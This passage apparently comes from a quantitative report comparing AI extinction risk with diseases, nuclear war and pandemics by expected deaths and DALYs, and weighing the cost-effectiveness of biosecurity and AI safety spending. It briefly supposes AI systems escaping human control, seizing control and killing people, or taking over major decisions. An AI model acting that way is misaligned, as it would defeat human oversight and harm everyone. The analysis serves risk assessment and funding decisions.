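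The assumed severity of a catastrophe can move AI by 20 places in the ranking, but the exact boundary of extinction matters little to the burden on people now alive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a catastrophe could kill billions and still fall short of extinction. If AI killed 90% of humanity instead of everyone, its burden would drop only from 160 million to 144 million DALYs, and its rank from 3rd to 4th. The difference between killing 90% and killing 10% matters far more, and forecast questions with a single threshold do not capture it.

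Discounting roughly halves AI's burden but hardly changes its rank, as long as the analyst discounts the other rows too. Neonatal disorders would fall from 170 million DALYs to about 75 million, because many of the years a newborn loses are far in the future, and AI would rank above them. AI would also drop clearly below stroke, which mostly kills older people and would still account for more than 100 million. The choice between 50 and 56 years per death affects AI's rank only because its undiscounted burden is so close to that of neonatal disorders.

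The effects multiply when an analyst makes several choices in the same direction. The burden is 5 million DALYs with the superforecasters' probability and a catastrophe that kills a quarter of humanity, which is less than the burden of typhoid and paratyphoid, ranked 81st. It is about 4.3 billion DALYs with the mean forecast and a ten-year period. Both figures can come from correct arithmetic, so a published rank for AI should always come with the probability, the period and the assumed death toll.

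### Turning the tournament's forecasts into deaths

One existing conversion of the 2022 tournament's results shows how easily the assumed death toll can go wrong. It multiplies the superforecasters' medians by the projected world population in 2100, which is about 10.3 billion, to get the expected deaths by that year:

- Extinction from AI: 0.38% × 10.3 billion = 39.3 million
- Catastrophe from AI: 2.13% × 10% of 10.3 billion = 22.0 million
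- Nuclear catastrophe: 4% × 10% of 10.3 billion = 41.4 million

The first two results cannot both be right, because the catastrophe forecast includes extinction and so cannot have the smaller toll. The error comes from assigning a death toll of exactly 10%, the question's minimum, to every catastrophe, including those in which everybody dies.

The solution is to separate extinction from the smaller catastrophes. If s is the average share of humanity that dies in a catastrophe short of extinction, then:

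expected deaths = population × [P(extinction) + s × (P(catastrophe) − P(extinction))]

The table applies this to the superforecasters' medians. All figures are millions of expected deaths by 2100.

| Cause | Original figure for catastrophe | Original figure for extinction | Corrected total, s = 10% | Corrected total, s = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 22.0 | 39.3 | 57 | 85 |
| Nuclear war | 41.4 | 7.7 | 48 | 109 |
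| Pathogens, natural and engineered | 18.6 | 1.2 | 20 | 47 |

The totals in the s = 10% column are minimums. If smaller catastrophes killed half of humanity on average, the total for AI would be 130 million, almost six times the original 22.0 million.

The tournament's figures also help estimate the average death toll of an AI catastrophe for the 2026 panel, which gave no separate forecast for extinction. Among the superforecasters, extinction made up 18% of the chance of an AI catastrophe. If every other AI catastrophe killed only the minimum 10% of humanity, the average toll would be 26% (18% + 0.1 × 82%), so the true average must be at least that high. The AI experts' medians imply at least 32.5%. The 25% average assumed in the first table is therefore slightly too low by the tournament's figures. If the average toll were 40%, the panel's "equal chances" row would rise from 86 million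 to 137 million DALYs and from 6th place to 4th. If it were only 10%, the row would fall to 34 million DALYs and 26th place.

The original conversion also applies the population of 2100 to the whole risk, although some of the risk comes earlier, when there are fewer people. Its 39.3 million expected deaths from extinction average about 500,000 a year over 78 years, compared with about 400,000 at today's population. It also converts only the superforecasters' answers, while the AI experts' 3% would have given about 310 million expected deaths from extinction alone.

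### Nuclear war and engineered pandemics

Whether AI or nuclear war ranks higher depends on which kind of catastrophe the analyst looks at. The superforecasters thought nuclear war almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, but AI about five times as likely as nuclear war to kill everyone. Assuming that catastrophes short of extinction from both causes kill the same share of humanity on average, AI has the larger burden only if that share is below 14%.

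There is no strong reason to expect the two tolls to be equal. If a nuclear war killed 12% of humanity and an AI catastrophe killed 40%, AI would rank ahead, while swapping those tolls would put nuclear war far ahead. The next table assumes that a catastrophe from each cause would kill a quarter of humanity, and converts the superforecasters' forecasts into annual figures at today's population.

| Cause | Expected deaths a year | DALYs a year | Rank |
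|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 1.13 million | 57 million | About 10th, level with diarrhoeal diseases |
| AI | 0.87 million | 43 million | 22nd, just below tuberculosis |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.22 million | 11 million | Below measles, which is 55th |

Based on the AI experts' medians, AI's expected burden would be 288 million DALYs a year, five times the figure for nuclear war in this list. But the two figures come from different groups of forecasters, and people who worry more about AI may also worry more about nuclear weapons. A fair comparison would use the same forecasters for every row.

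The low figure for engineered pathogens calls for some caution because, unlike the forecasts for AI, the forecasts behind it were not debated and revised by the participants. They put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 0.8% and the chance of extinction at 0.01%. The organisers left the pathogen questions out of the main tournament because their funders worried about spreading dangerous information, and asked them in a single survey afterwards.

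The threshold also excludes most of the burden of pandemics. In the model by Madhav and colleagues, natural pandemics cause the loss of about 110 million years of life a year, nearly all of it in pandemics that would kill much less than a tenth of humanity. So pandemics as a whole rank well above AI on the superforecasters' figures, even though engineered pandemics above the threshold rank far below AI.

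AI accidents below the threshold are also missing, but the available forecasts do not show that they would add much to the expected burden. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. If each such event killed exactly 50 people, the expected toll would be about two deaths a year. The true average per event is surely higher, but it would have to be thousands of times higher to affect the ranking.

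Experts also give high probabilities for larger accidents. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. For 18 of them, it reports at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years if current trends continue. Its examples of catastrophic harm are more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A 10% chance of a million deaths in five years comes to about 21,000 expected deaths a year, or 1 million DALYs. That may be too high for some of the risks, because a purely financial disaster would also count as catastrophic.

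### Counting one death under two causes

Suppose a terrorist group uses an AI system to design a virus that kills a billion people. One forecaster might call this an AI catastrophe and another an engineered pandemic. If the table has a row for each, the same billion deaths could be counted in both.

Forecast questions differ in which catastrophes they count as AI risk. The 2026 panel considered catastrophes "directly caused by AI", which might exclude a virus that people designed and released with some help from a chatbot. Kauk's prompt asked the language models to choose the most likely cause of an AI disaster, and the malicious-use option explicitly included AI-assisted bioterrorism. Hardly any models chose it, and 88% of the answers named loss of control over AI. Those answers could still overlap with biological risk, because an AI system that had escaped human control might use a virus.

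War raises the same problem. In a set of forecasts for possible precursors of existential risk, the forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) noted that its estimates for war and AI overlapped, and that it was unclear where wars caused by AI belonged.

To add two rows correctly, the analyst has to subtract the overlap:

P(AI or pathogen) = P(AI) + P(pathogen) − P(both)

The superforecasters put the risk at 2.13% for AI and 0.8% for engineered pathogens. If AI played a part in half of the engineered pandemics, and the AI forecast already included them, the combined risk would be 2.13% + 0.8% − 0.4% = 2.53%, rather than 2.93%. The total would fall by only about a seventh. But assigning the shared cases to AI would halve the listed risk from engineered pathogens, so biosecurity would look half as important even though the danger from pathogens had not changed.

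The error can be much larger when many rows overlap. For the 18 AI risks that each have a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years, the chance that at least one does so would be 85% if the risks were independent and 10% if they all described the same event.

The GBD already assigns each death with two causes to one underlying cause, so that the rows add up to the total. About 210,000 people with HIV died of tuberculosis in 2023, and *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories* counts all of them under HIV/AIDS. Counting them under tuberculosis instead would lower deaths from HIV/AIDS from 833,000 to 623,000 and raise those from tuberculosis from 1.01 million to 1.22 million. Either rule works if researchers apply it consistently and publish the shared cases separately.

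Another option is to treat AI partly as a risk factor. High systolic blood pressure accounts for 8.4% of all DALYs, but the GBD doesn't list it as a disease. The GBD counts deaths under heart disease, stroke and other conditions, then shows in a separate table how many of those deaths it attributes to high blood pressure. Risk factors can overlap, so adding their shares together can count the same burden twice.

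For AI, this would mean leaving the billion deaths from the virus under engineered pandemics and reporting separately how many of them would not have happened without AI. Only catastrophes that fit no other category, such as an AI system seizing control and killing people by several means, would need their own row. This seems better for a research funder, because vaccines and disease surveillance could prevent some of the pandemic deaths whoever or whatever designed the virus.

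The 2026 panel's two scenarios give a rough estimate of AI's share of the total risk. In the rapid scenario, the risk from all causes by 2100 was 15%, and the median expert attributed about 67% of it to AI. In the slow scenario, AI's share was about 30% and the forecast for AI alone was 2%, which implies a risk from all causes of about 7%, though dividing medians from different people is inexact. Faster progress would add about 8 percentage points to the total, the same amount it adds to the forecast for AI alone.

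That match suggests that the AI forecast already includes most of the experts' extra concern about fast progress. Some of them argued that AI is becoming so involved in every path to catastrophe that a disaster without it is hard to imagine, while others considered the remaining dangers substantial on their own. An analyst who uses the panel's AI forecast should therefore not also raise the estimates for nuclear war and pandemics to account for AI's influence on them.

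## Estimating cost per life-year: a biosecurity study and its critics

A funder with a burden ranking still needs to know what it costs to reduce each risk. The usual measure is the cost per life-year saved, which health services use to choose between treatments. In 2017, Millett and Snyder-Beattie published the best-known calculation of this kind for extinction risk. It concerns biosecurity, meaning protection against dangerous diseases, whether they arise in nature, escape from a laboratory or come from a weapon. The philosopher Thorstad, their main critic, calls their study the most cited discussion of existential risks from biology.

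### The formula

cost per life-year = C / (N × L × R)

C is the cost of a programme, N is the expected number of catastrophes in a century without it, L is the number of life-years lost in each, and R is the share of the risk that the programme removes. Multiplying N, L and R gives the expected number of life-years saved.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie apply the formula to a plan to bring every country's human and animal health systems up to minimum international standards. In 2014, only a third of countries reported meeting the standards then in force. Better systems would identify an unfamiliar disease sooner, and hospitals that can treat symptoms save lives even when there is no vaccine. The World Bank had estimated the cost at $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion a year, and from this Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimate that a century of protection would cost about $250 billion.

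For L they use 10^16 life-years, the rounded figure for a million-year future. R is a relative reduction of 1%, so it would lower a 2% risk to 1.98%, not to 1%. If the risk of extinction is 2% per century, the result is:

$250 billion / (0.02 × 10^16 × 0.01) = $0.125 per life-year

### Three sources for the risk

Since no biological catastrophe on this scale has happened, Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimate N in three ways. They describe all three estimates as initial guesses, useful only for comparing orders of magnitude.

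The first is an informal survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford. The median participant gave a 0.05% chance that a natural pandemic would cause human extinction by 2100, and a 2% chance that an engineered one would. Nobody had tested the participants' skill at forecasting, and, like the Harvard audience, they were probably more worried than most.

The second estimate starts from a 2015 assessment of laboratory accidents by the firm Gryphon Scientific, which put the chance that American research on potential pandemic pathogens would accidentally start a global pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1% a year. Millett and Snyder-Beattie double this to include deliberate misuse, then multiply by four because they assume that three-quarters of the research takes place in other countries. They also assume that one in 10,000 of these pandemics would end in an existential catastrophe,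 a figure they call somewhat arbitrary and deliberately very low. If it were one in 1,000, the cost per life-year would be a tenth as high.

The third is a power law, a curve on which each tenfold increase in the death toll makes an event rarer by the same factor. For chemical and biological terrorism, past research suggests:

P(more than x deaths) = x^(−0.5)

An attack that kills 1,000 people is therefore about 30 times rarer than one that kills a single person, and the chance that an attack kills more than 5 billion is 0.000014. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume one attack a year and a 10% chance that an attack of that size leads to extinction, which gives an extinction risk of 0.00014 per century. A similar calculation for biological weapons in war gives 0.00005.

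This estimate extrapolates a curve fitted to past attacks far beyond the data. Of the 42 bioterrorism incidents the study lists elsewhere, only the American anthrax letters of 2001 killed anyone, with five deaths. The result is also sensitive to the curve's exponent, and using 0.6 instead of 0.5 would make the estimated risk from terrorism about nine times lower. The estimate could equally be too low, because the curve leaves out advances in biotechnology, which Millett and Snyder-Beattie consider the main source of future risk.

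Of the three ranges, only the laboratory range runs from a low to a high estimate of the same danger. The ends of the survey range are the answers for natural and engineered pandemics, and the ends of the power-law range are the results for war and terrorism. Each pair covers separate dangers, so an analyst who wanted the total risk would add the two figures.

### What a life-year costs

| Source of N | N per century | All future people | Discounted at 1% | Discounted at 5% | People now alive |
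|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 0.0005 to 0.02 | $0.125 to $5 | $770 to $30,000 | $1,300 to $52,000 | $3,000 to $122,000 |
| Laboratory accidents | 0.0000016 to 0.00008 | $31 to $1,600 | $190,000 to $9.7 million | $330,000 to $16 million | $760,000 to $38 million |
| Power law | 0.00005 to 0.00014 | $18 to $50 | $110,000 to $310,000 | $190,000 to $500,000 | $440,000 to $1.2 million |

The last column is a recalculation. It replaces 10^16 with the 410 billion undiscounted life-years of people now alive.

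Millett and Snyder-Beattie compare their results with a threshold of $100,000 per life-year in good health, which rich countries generally accept for medical treatment. If all future people count, the programme costs well under this threshold on every estimate of the risk. With discounting, it costs less than the threshold only on the survey's figures, and they conclude that ordinary health care is better value on the two lower estimates. The results are similar if only people now alive count, except that the programme costs slightly more than the threshold on the survey's figure for natural pandemics.

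The discount rate seems to matter little. Raising it from 1% to 5% reduces the value of the future about fivefold, from roughly 1 trillion life-years to 200 billion, but also cuts the cost of a century of protection from about $160 billion to $50 billion. These assumptions reproduce the published figures to within about 5%. One of them is that the extinction the programme prevents would otherwise happen immediately. If the risk were spread evenly over the century, the survey's best case would be about $1,250 at 1% and $6,250 at 5%, still well below $100,000.

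Millett and Snyder-Beattie also calculate what the programme would achieve against smaller attacks. From historical records, they expect about 100 incidents per century with up to ten deaths each, ten with 100 to 1,000 deaths, and one with 10,000 to 100,000. They assume the programme would prevent 20% of these deaths, which gives a cost of between $250,000 and $250 million per life-year. Preventing extinction therefore looks at least 100 times as cost-effective, even on the lowest estimate of the risk.

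That comparison leaves out everything between 100,000 deaths and extinction, including the ordinary pandemics that the World Bank's plan was meant to prevent. If the programme prevented 20% of the 2.5 million deaths a year that Madhav and colleagues expect, at 45 years of life each, it would save 2.25 billion life-years over a century:

$250 billion / 2.25 billion = about $110 per life-year

With the older estimate of 720,000 deaths a year, the cost would be about $390. Both figures are far below the $3,000 for preventing extinction among people now alive. The World Bank (2013) made the same case in dollars, comparing a cost of $3.4 billion a year with expected benefits of at least $37 billion. Preventing 20% of pandemics might prevent less than 20% of the deaths if the programme mostly stopped milder pandemics. But even if the programme had only a quarter of the assumed effect, a government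 that cared only about its present citizens would have good reason to pay for it without considering extinction.

### Where the 1% comes from

R is the weakest figure in the formula. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite the World Bank's *People, Pathogens and Our Planet* (2012) for the 20%, and extend it from natural pandemics to biological attacks. For extinction they lower it to 1%, because anyone who built a disease to end humanity would probably design it to overcome medical defences. Lowering the figure makes sense, but they offer no trial, model or past case to support 1% over 5% or 0.01%.

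The cost per life-year is inversely proportional to R, so halving R doubles the cost. The table uses the survey's 2% risk from engineered pandemics.

| Share of extinction risk removed | All future people | People now alive |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $0.006 | $150 |
| 1% | $0.125 | $3,000 |
| 0.1% | $1.25 | $30,000 |
| 0.01% | $12.50 | $305,000 |

Millett and Snyder-Beattie point out that the comparison between extinction and smaller attacks does not depend on the $250 billion, because a cheaper programme would lower every cost by the same proportion. But the comparison does depend on the ratio between the 20% and the 1%. If better hospitals and surveillance did nothing against a designed disease, the programme would save no life-years from extinction, whatever it cost.

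Cheaper measures might be more cost-effective. The office that supports the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons, had three staff and cost less than $1 million in 2017, while the equivalent organisation for chemical weapons had a budget of about $77 million. Spending $77 million a year to control biological weapons would cost $7.7 billion over a century. This spending would need to lower the extinction risk by only 0.03% to match the larger programme's cost per life-year, but nobody has measured whether it would. Millett and Snyder-Beattie recommend more research on the risks before anyone commits large sums on such unreliable evidence.

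### Thorstad's corrections

In a 2023 working paper accepted by the journal *Ethics*, Thorstad keeps the population of 10 billion and the 1% reduction but challenges the assumption that preventing one catastrophe secures the next million years.

Part of the problem is a confusion between cumulative risk and the risk in each period. Bostrom claimed that lowering extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million lives, since 10^−8 × 10^16 lives = 10^8 lives. Thorstad points out that this holds only if the reduction applies to the cumulative risk over the billion years Bostrom considers. To have even a 10^−8 chance of surviving that long, humanity would need an average risk of no more than about two in a million per century. Many writers who worry about extinction put the risk for this century at 15% to 20%, and people today have little control over the risk in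 later centuries.

Background risk lowers the value further. Write r for the total risk of extinction per century and b for the biological part of it. Ten billion people live 10^12 life-years in a century. If r never changes, the expected number of life-years ahead is:

10^12 × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] ≈ 10^12 × (1 − r) / r

This comes to 4 trillion life-years if the total risk is 20% per century, and 99 trillion if it is 1%. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's figure is 10^16 life-years, or 10,000 trillion.

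Now suppose that a programme lowers the biological risk by 1% for one century only. The chance of surviving this century rises by 0.01b. On Thorstad's model, each survival is worth 10^12 / r life-years, counting this century and all the later ones that humanity can expect to reach. The programme therefore adds:

10^12 × 0.01b / r life-years

With b = 2% and r = 20%, that is 1 billion life-years, and the cost rises from $0.125 to $250 per life-year. If the programme instead lowered the biological risk by 1% in every future century, it would add 10^12 × 0.01b / [r(r − 0.01b)] life-years, and the cost would be $50 per life-year.

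| Source of N | Original result | Every century, r = 20% | One century, r = 20% | One century, r = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | $0.125 to $5 | $50 to $2,000 | $250 to $10,000 | $25 to $500 |
| Laboratory accidents | $31 to $1,600 | $12,500 to $625,000 | $62,500 to $3.1 million | $3,100 to $156,000 |
| Power law | $18 to $50 | $7,100 to $20,000 | $36,000 to $100,000 | $1,800 to $5,000 |

Some of these figures differ from those in the working paper, which gives the survey's lower risk as 0.005 where Millett and Snyder-Beattie have 0.0005. This error makes the upper costs in the survey row ten times too low, so the one-century figure at 20% total risk appears as $1,000 instead of $10,000. The working paper also gives $13 as the lowest one-century cost at 1% total risk, but that requires a biological risk of 2%, which is more than the total. Capping biological risk at 1%, as specified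 in one of the paper's footnotes, gives $25. Both corrections raise the programme's estimated costs, which strengthens Thorstad's argument.

Thorstad compares the results with malaria nets, which save a life for about $5,000, or roughly $100 per life-year. After the corrections for background risk and a single century, the programme costs less per life-year than the nets only if the survey's higher estimates are used and the total risk is low.

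Under this formula, a high total risk makes each century of survival worth less, because humanity would probably not last long anyway. This complicates the usual argument for spending on extinction risks, which is that the danger is high. If all of the risk were biological, b and r would cancel, and the programme would add 10 billion life-years, at $25 each, whether the risk was 1% or 50%.

The $250 billion pays for one century of protection, so the one-century formula represents Millett and Snyder-Beattie's calculation more fairly than Thorstad's reading, which has the study assuming a 1% reduction in every century. The one-century formula gives their result if r is 0.01% per century, which implies an expected future of about a million years for humanity. The cumulative-risk and background-risk objections are then a single disagreement about whether the risk in later centuries will be closer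 to 0.01% or 20%.

A separate objection concerns multiplying averages. A dangerous world has a high N and a low L, because humanity is unlikely to survive there for long, so the average of N × L can be much smaller than the average N times the average L. Take two equally likely worlds:

| | Risk this century | Life-years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous world | 3.9% | 10^12 |
| Safe world | 0.1% | 2 × 10^16 |
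| Average | 2% | about 10^16 |

Multiplying the two averages gives an expected loss of 2 × 10^14 life-years. Calculating the loss in each world before averaging gives 10^13, so the true cost per life-year is 20 times higher. Thorstad mentions this problem only in a footnote, but it could matter as much as some of the main corrections.

In the blog post *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, Thorstad also considers estimates of a 1.0% to 3.3% chance of existential biological catastrophe by 2100 too high. The series that includes this post gives a dozen reasons why many specialists in biosecurity and public health are sceptical. If these specialists are right, the survey's 2% is too high, and the laboratory and power-law rows should get more weight.

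### Will the risk stay high?

The main reply to Thorstad is that the risk need not stay constant. Humanity may be passing through an unusually dangerous period, after which the risk falls to a very low level and stays there. Thorstad calls this the Time of Perils Hypothesis and accepts that it could restore the high value of preventing extinction, but doubts that it is true.

The hypothesis does not have to be likely to make a large difference. Suppose there is a chance q that the risk falls to 0.01% per century after this one, and that otherwise it stays at 20%. The life-years at stake are then:

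q × 10^16 + (1 − q) × 5 × 10^12

| Chance that the risk falls | Survey | Laboratory accidents | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $250 to $10,000 | $62,500 to $3.1 million | $36,000 to $100,000 |
| 0.1% | $83 to $3,300 | $21,000 to $1.0 million | $12,000 to $33,000 |
| 1% | $12 to $480 | $3,000 to $149,000 | $1,700 to $4,800 |
| 10% | $1.24 to $50 | $310 to $15,600 | $180 to $500 |

Even a 1% chance lowers the cost about 20-fold. If the dangerous period lasted three centuries instead of one, the costs in the bottom row would rise by about half, because humanity would have to survive two more centuries at a 20% risk per century.

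In the online discussion of Thorstad's paper, Toby Ord argued that it is reasonable to assume humanity will last as long as a typical species, and more contentious to assume that the risk will stay high. The nautilus, a shelled sea animal, belongs to a family that has survived for about 500 million years. A one-in-400 chance that humanity lasts as long would by itself give an expected future of 1.25 million years, more than the million years in the original calculation. But the nautilus does not build weapons, so its history is weak evidence about dangers that come from technology. The most important question, which one reader raised, is why a persistently high risk should be the more contentious assumption.

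*Extinction risk and longtermism* gives more specific reasons to expect the risk to fall. Some dangers, such as asteroids, recur for as long as people are exposed to them, but others may occur only once. Superintelligent AI might destroy humanity when it first appears, but if people survive its arrival, the danger may not return, and a well-behaved system might even protect them from other risks. Assuming a constant risk also gives implausible results over long periods. At the Stern Review's assumed risk of 0.1% a year, humanity has a 90% chance of surviving a century but less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years.

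Uncertainty about the rate also raises the expected length of the future. If r is equally likely to be 1% or 20% per century, the life-years at stake average 52 trillion, whereas using the average rate of 10.5% would give only 9.5 trillion. The essay puts the chance that something secures humanity's long-term survival at 5% to 10%. When a reader asked why the estimate was not 0.5% or 50%, the author replied that it was a subjective judgement.

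In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, the pseudonymous writer Bentham's Bulldog (2025) suggests a 10% chance that near-zero risk is achievable and a 10% chance that nothing else kills everyone first. Together these make preventing a catastrophe about 100 times less valuable. That reduction hardly matters if the future might contain 10^52 people, as Bentham's Bulldog supposes, but it matters much more with Millett and Snyder-Beattie's 10^16 life-years. A hundredfold increase in their cost per life-year would raise the survey's range to between $12.50 and $500 and the laboratory range to between $3,100 and $160,000. The programme would then no longer clearly be more cost-effective than malaria nets, so the reply succeeds only for people who accept the far larger future.

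A commenter on *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* objects that the argument has changed. It began with the simple claim that dangerous technology threatens a large future, and now also requires that some technology will remove nearly all other risks and that people will use it well. Funders who don't expect superintelligence have little reason to accept those additions. Thorstad adds that keeping the risk low would require every later generation to make sacrifices mostly for people not yet born, without being able to bind the generations after it. Ord agrees that this is hard and often overlooked.

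The replies restore much of the value that Thorstad's corrections remove, but most of it then comes from an unlikely scenario. If there is a 1% chance that the risk falls, that scenario supplies 95% of the life-years at stake. Ord suggests that critics would do better to accept such estimates as averages and ask whether decisions should be based on an average that depends so heavily on unlikely outcomes. The dispute hardly matters to a funder who counts only people now alive, because the survey's range of $3,000 to $122,000 per life-year does not depend on how long humanity lasts, though it still depends on the assumed 1%.

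## Estimating how much risk AI safety research removes

A calculation for AI safety research, meaning work on making AI systems do what people intend and on supervising them, requires a figure like the 1% cut in extinction risk that the biosecurity study assumed. There is even less evidence for such a figure in AI safety than in biosecurity. Nobody has measured a fall in the chance of extinction from AI after spending on reducing it. Forecasts of the risk change in response to all kinds of news about AI, so a lower forecast would not show what the research had achieved. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* acknowledges that much of its result depends on this one input.

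### The effect a funder needs to know

Suppose the field has spent $2 billion and removed 0.2 percentage points of risk. The average cost is $100 million for each 0.01 percentage points. The next $1 billion might remove half as much risk per dollar, because the best projects already have money, or it might remove more, because it can build on the early work. A funder deciding today needs to know this marginal effect, but most published estimates give the average.

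It also matters whether a cut in risk is relative or absolute. Mistaking a relative cut of 1% for a cut of one percentage point would overstate the benefit 33-fold if the risk of extinction by 2100 is 3%, as the AI experts estimated, and about 260-fold if it is 0.38%, as the superforecasters estimated.

### Working backwards from a benchmark

Funders can avoid guessing the effect of safety research by calculating how large it would have to be to match a benchmark of $100 per life-year, roughly the cost of saving lives with malaria nets. At that rate, $1 billion of research must save 10 million life-years. To do that, it must prevent 200,000 deaths, assuming each death prevented saves 50 life-years. The table compares this with the expected deaths from AI-caused human extinction by 2100.

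| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Expected deaths | 39.3 million | About 310 million |
| Relative cut needed from $1 billion | 0.5% | 0.06% |
| Absolute cut needed from $1 billion | 0.002 points | 0.002 points |

The absolute cut in risk is the same in both columns because each percentage point removed saves the same expected number of lives, whatever the starting risk. At this benchmark, a funder can pay up to about $5 billion to remove 0.01 percentage points of extinction risk. The expected deaths are based on the projected population for 2100. With today's population, the required cuts would be about a quarter larger.

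Given the break-even figure, a supporter of the research has to argue only that $1 billion would remove at least one part in 200 of the risk, or one part in 1,500 on the experts' forecast, rather than defend a precise estimate of the effect. The small size of these reductions does not make them plausible, because most ways of spending $1 billion would have no effect on AI risk.

### What evidence could show an effect that small

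Researchers cannot directly measure how much risk AI safety research removes. NunoSempere (2026), in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, points out that a randomised trial would need many copies of the world, some with the research and some without. By the usual sample-size formula, the trial would need about 160 million Earths in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.5% relative cut in a 0.38% risk.

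Trials that measure intermediate results are more realistic. An evaluator could compare applicants who narrowly won a research fellowship with those who narrowly missed one, and see how many in each group went on to do useful safety work. Other possible measures are papers, new insights and laws passed. NunoSempere recommends such estimates, but warns that most programmes are too small for good statistics and that few organisations have tried randomisation.

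To get from such results to extinction risk, the analyst has to estimate each remaining step. Here is an invented example for a $1 billion programme:

- The research produces a method that works on dangerous systems (10%).
- The developers of those systems use it (30%).
- It is ready in time (50%).
- Nobody else would have produced it (30%).
- It removes a fifth of the risk (20%).

The product is 0.09%, which is enough on the experts' forecast but not on the superforecasters'. Evidence from past cases might improve the estimates of how often companies adopt outside safety methods and how often two teams make the same discovery. The first and last steps are harder to estimate because they concern systems more capable than any researchers can test today.

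### Jones's case for spending 1% of GDP

Economists have instead asked how much safety is worth. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) begins with COVID-19. The United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP, through reduced economic activity, in response to a disease with a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large, so a similar effort might be worthwhile. Jones does not claim that 4% was the right amount. The comparison is also limited because a country can see within weeks whether closing restaurants reduces infections, but it gets no such signal from funding AI safety research.

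The main argument uses the value of a statistical life (VSL), which American agencies set at about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person ($85,000). Spread over 10 to 20 years, that would justify spending 5% to 10% of income a year if the spending removed the whole risk.

To allow for spending that removes only some of it, Jones uses a function that can be written as:

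remaining risk = R × [(1 − m) + m × (1 − q)^(sT)]

R is the risk with no spending, and m is the share of it that spending could remove. The effectiveness of spending, q, is the fraction of that share that a full year's GDP would eliminate. The country spends a share s of its GDP each year for T years, and each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before. In the central case, R is 1%, m and q are both 50%, and T is ten years.

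Jones finds that the best level of spending in the central case is 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The answer depends heavily on effectiveness:

| Change to the central case | Best spending, as a share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
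| Either of those 20% figures falls to 10% | Nothing |
| The initial risk is 0.1% | Nothing |

The best budget is also smaller when spending is very effective, because less money is needed to remove the risk. The last row matters for anyone who trusts the superforecasters, whose estimate of 0.38% by 2100 is only about 0.05% per decade if the risk is spread evenly.

Since nobody knows the true values, Jones ran 10 million simulations in which m ranged from 0 to 100%, q from 0 to 99%, the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million, and the period from 5 to 20 years.

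| Simulation | Average best spending | Cases with no spending | Cases with at least 1% of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of 0–2%, present people only | 8.1% | 33.1% | 65.1% |
| Risk of 0–2%, plus as many future people as are alive now | 18.4% | 15.0% | 84.2% |
| Risk of 0–10%, present people only | 20.7% | 12.8% | 86.5% |

Jones concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most cases, even if future generations count for nothing.

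However, the model seems to undercount the cost. In the central case, the risk is 1% and research could remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable risk, or 0.25 percentage points. At $10 million per life, this reduction is worth $25,000 per person but would cost $85,000. Spending the recommended 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person and remove a third of a percentage point, worth about $33,000. The published optimum follows if the model includes the effect of ten years' spending but subtracts the cost of only one year.

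Charging for all ten years has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. The 15.8% would then be the best spending for a 10% risk, and the 8.3% that Jones gives for a 0.5% risk would be the best for a 5% risk. At the central 1% risk, the best spending would be zero, as it probably would be in most simulations in the first row. So the case for spending several per cent of GDP still holds for people who put the chance of extinction within a decade at 5% or 10%, but not for those who put it at 1%, unless they expect the spending to reduce risk more than Jones assumes.

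In Jones's central case, spending 1% of American GDP a year for ten years, about $2.8 trillion in total, removes only 0.03 percentage points of risk. Jones chose the effectiveness figures as plausible values and did not derive them from any record of what safety research has achieved.

### Two other economic estimates

Shulman and Thornley also rely on what Americans will pay for their own safety, so their argument does not depend on valuing future generations. They compare the $646 billion benefit of cutting the risk of global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points with the cost of a package of measures, which would be less than $400 billion. The package includes vaccines, protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear arms control, and AI safety research.

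They support the 0.1-point figure with a thought experiment about a huge set of worlds that differ only in the ways we are uncertain about our own. They judge that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one world in 1,000, and call this a low bar. Their best guess is 0.5 points, which makes the benefits more than five times the costs. The ratio exceeds 20 if a life is valued at $11.8 million instead of $7 million and the discount rate is 3% instead of 7%.

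The required reduction looks larger in relative terms. The package would have to remove about 5% of the 1.85% risk per decade that Shulman and Thornley estimate, or 27% on their best guess. AI safety and governance make up at most $10 billion of the cost, and Shulman and Thornley don't estimate their effect separately. On the cautious assumptions, that $10 billion would pay for itself by reducing risk by about 0.0015 percentage points. But the package as a whole could pass the test even if the AI part did nothing, because the pandemic measures, on their figures, are worth funding just to prevent outbreaks like COVID-19.

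Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much risk a planner acting for everyone should accept in return for faster growth. Without an AI takeover of major decisions, the economy grows at 1.75% a year. With one, it might grow at 30%, or everyone might die at once. If W₀ is the total welfare expected without the takeover and W₁ the welfare if it goes well, the highest acceptable chance of extinction is:

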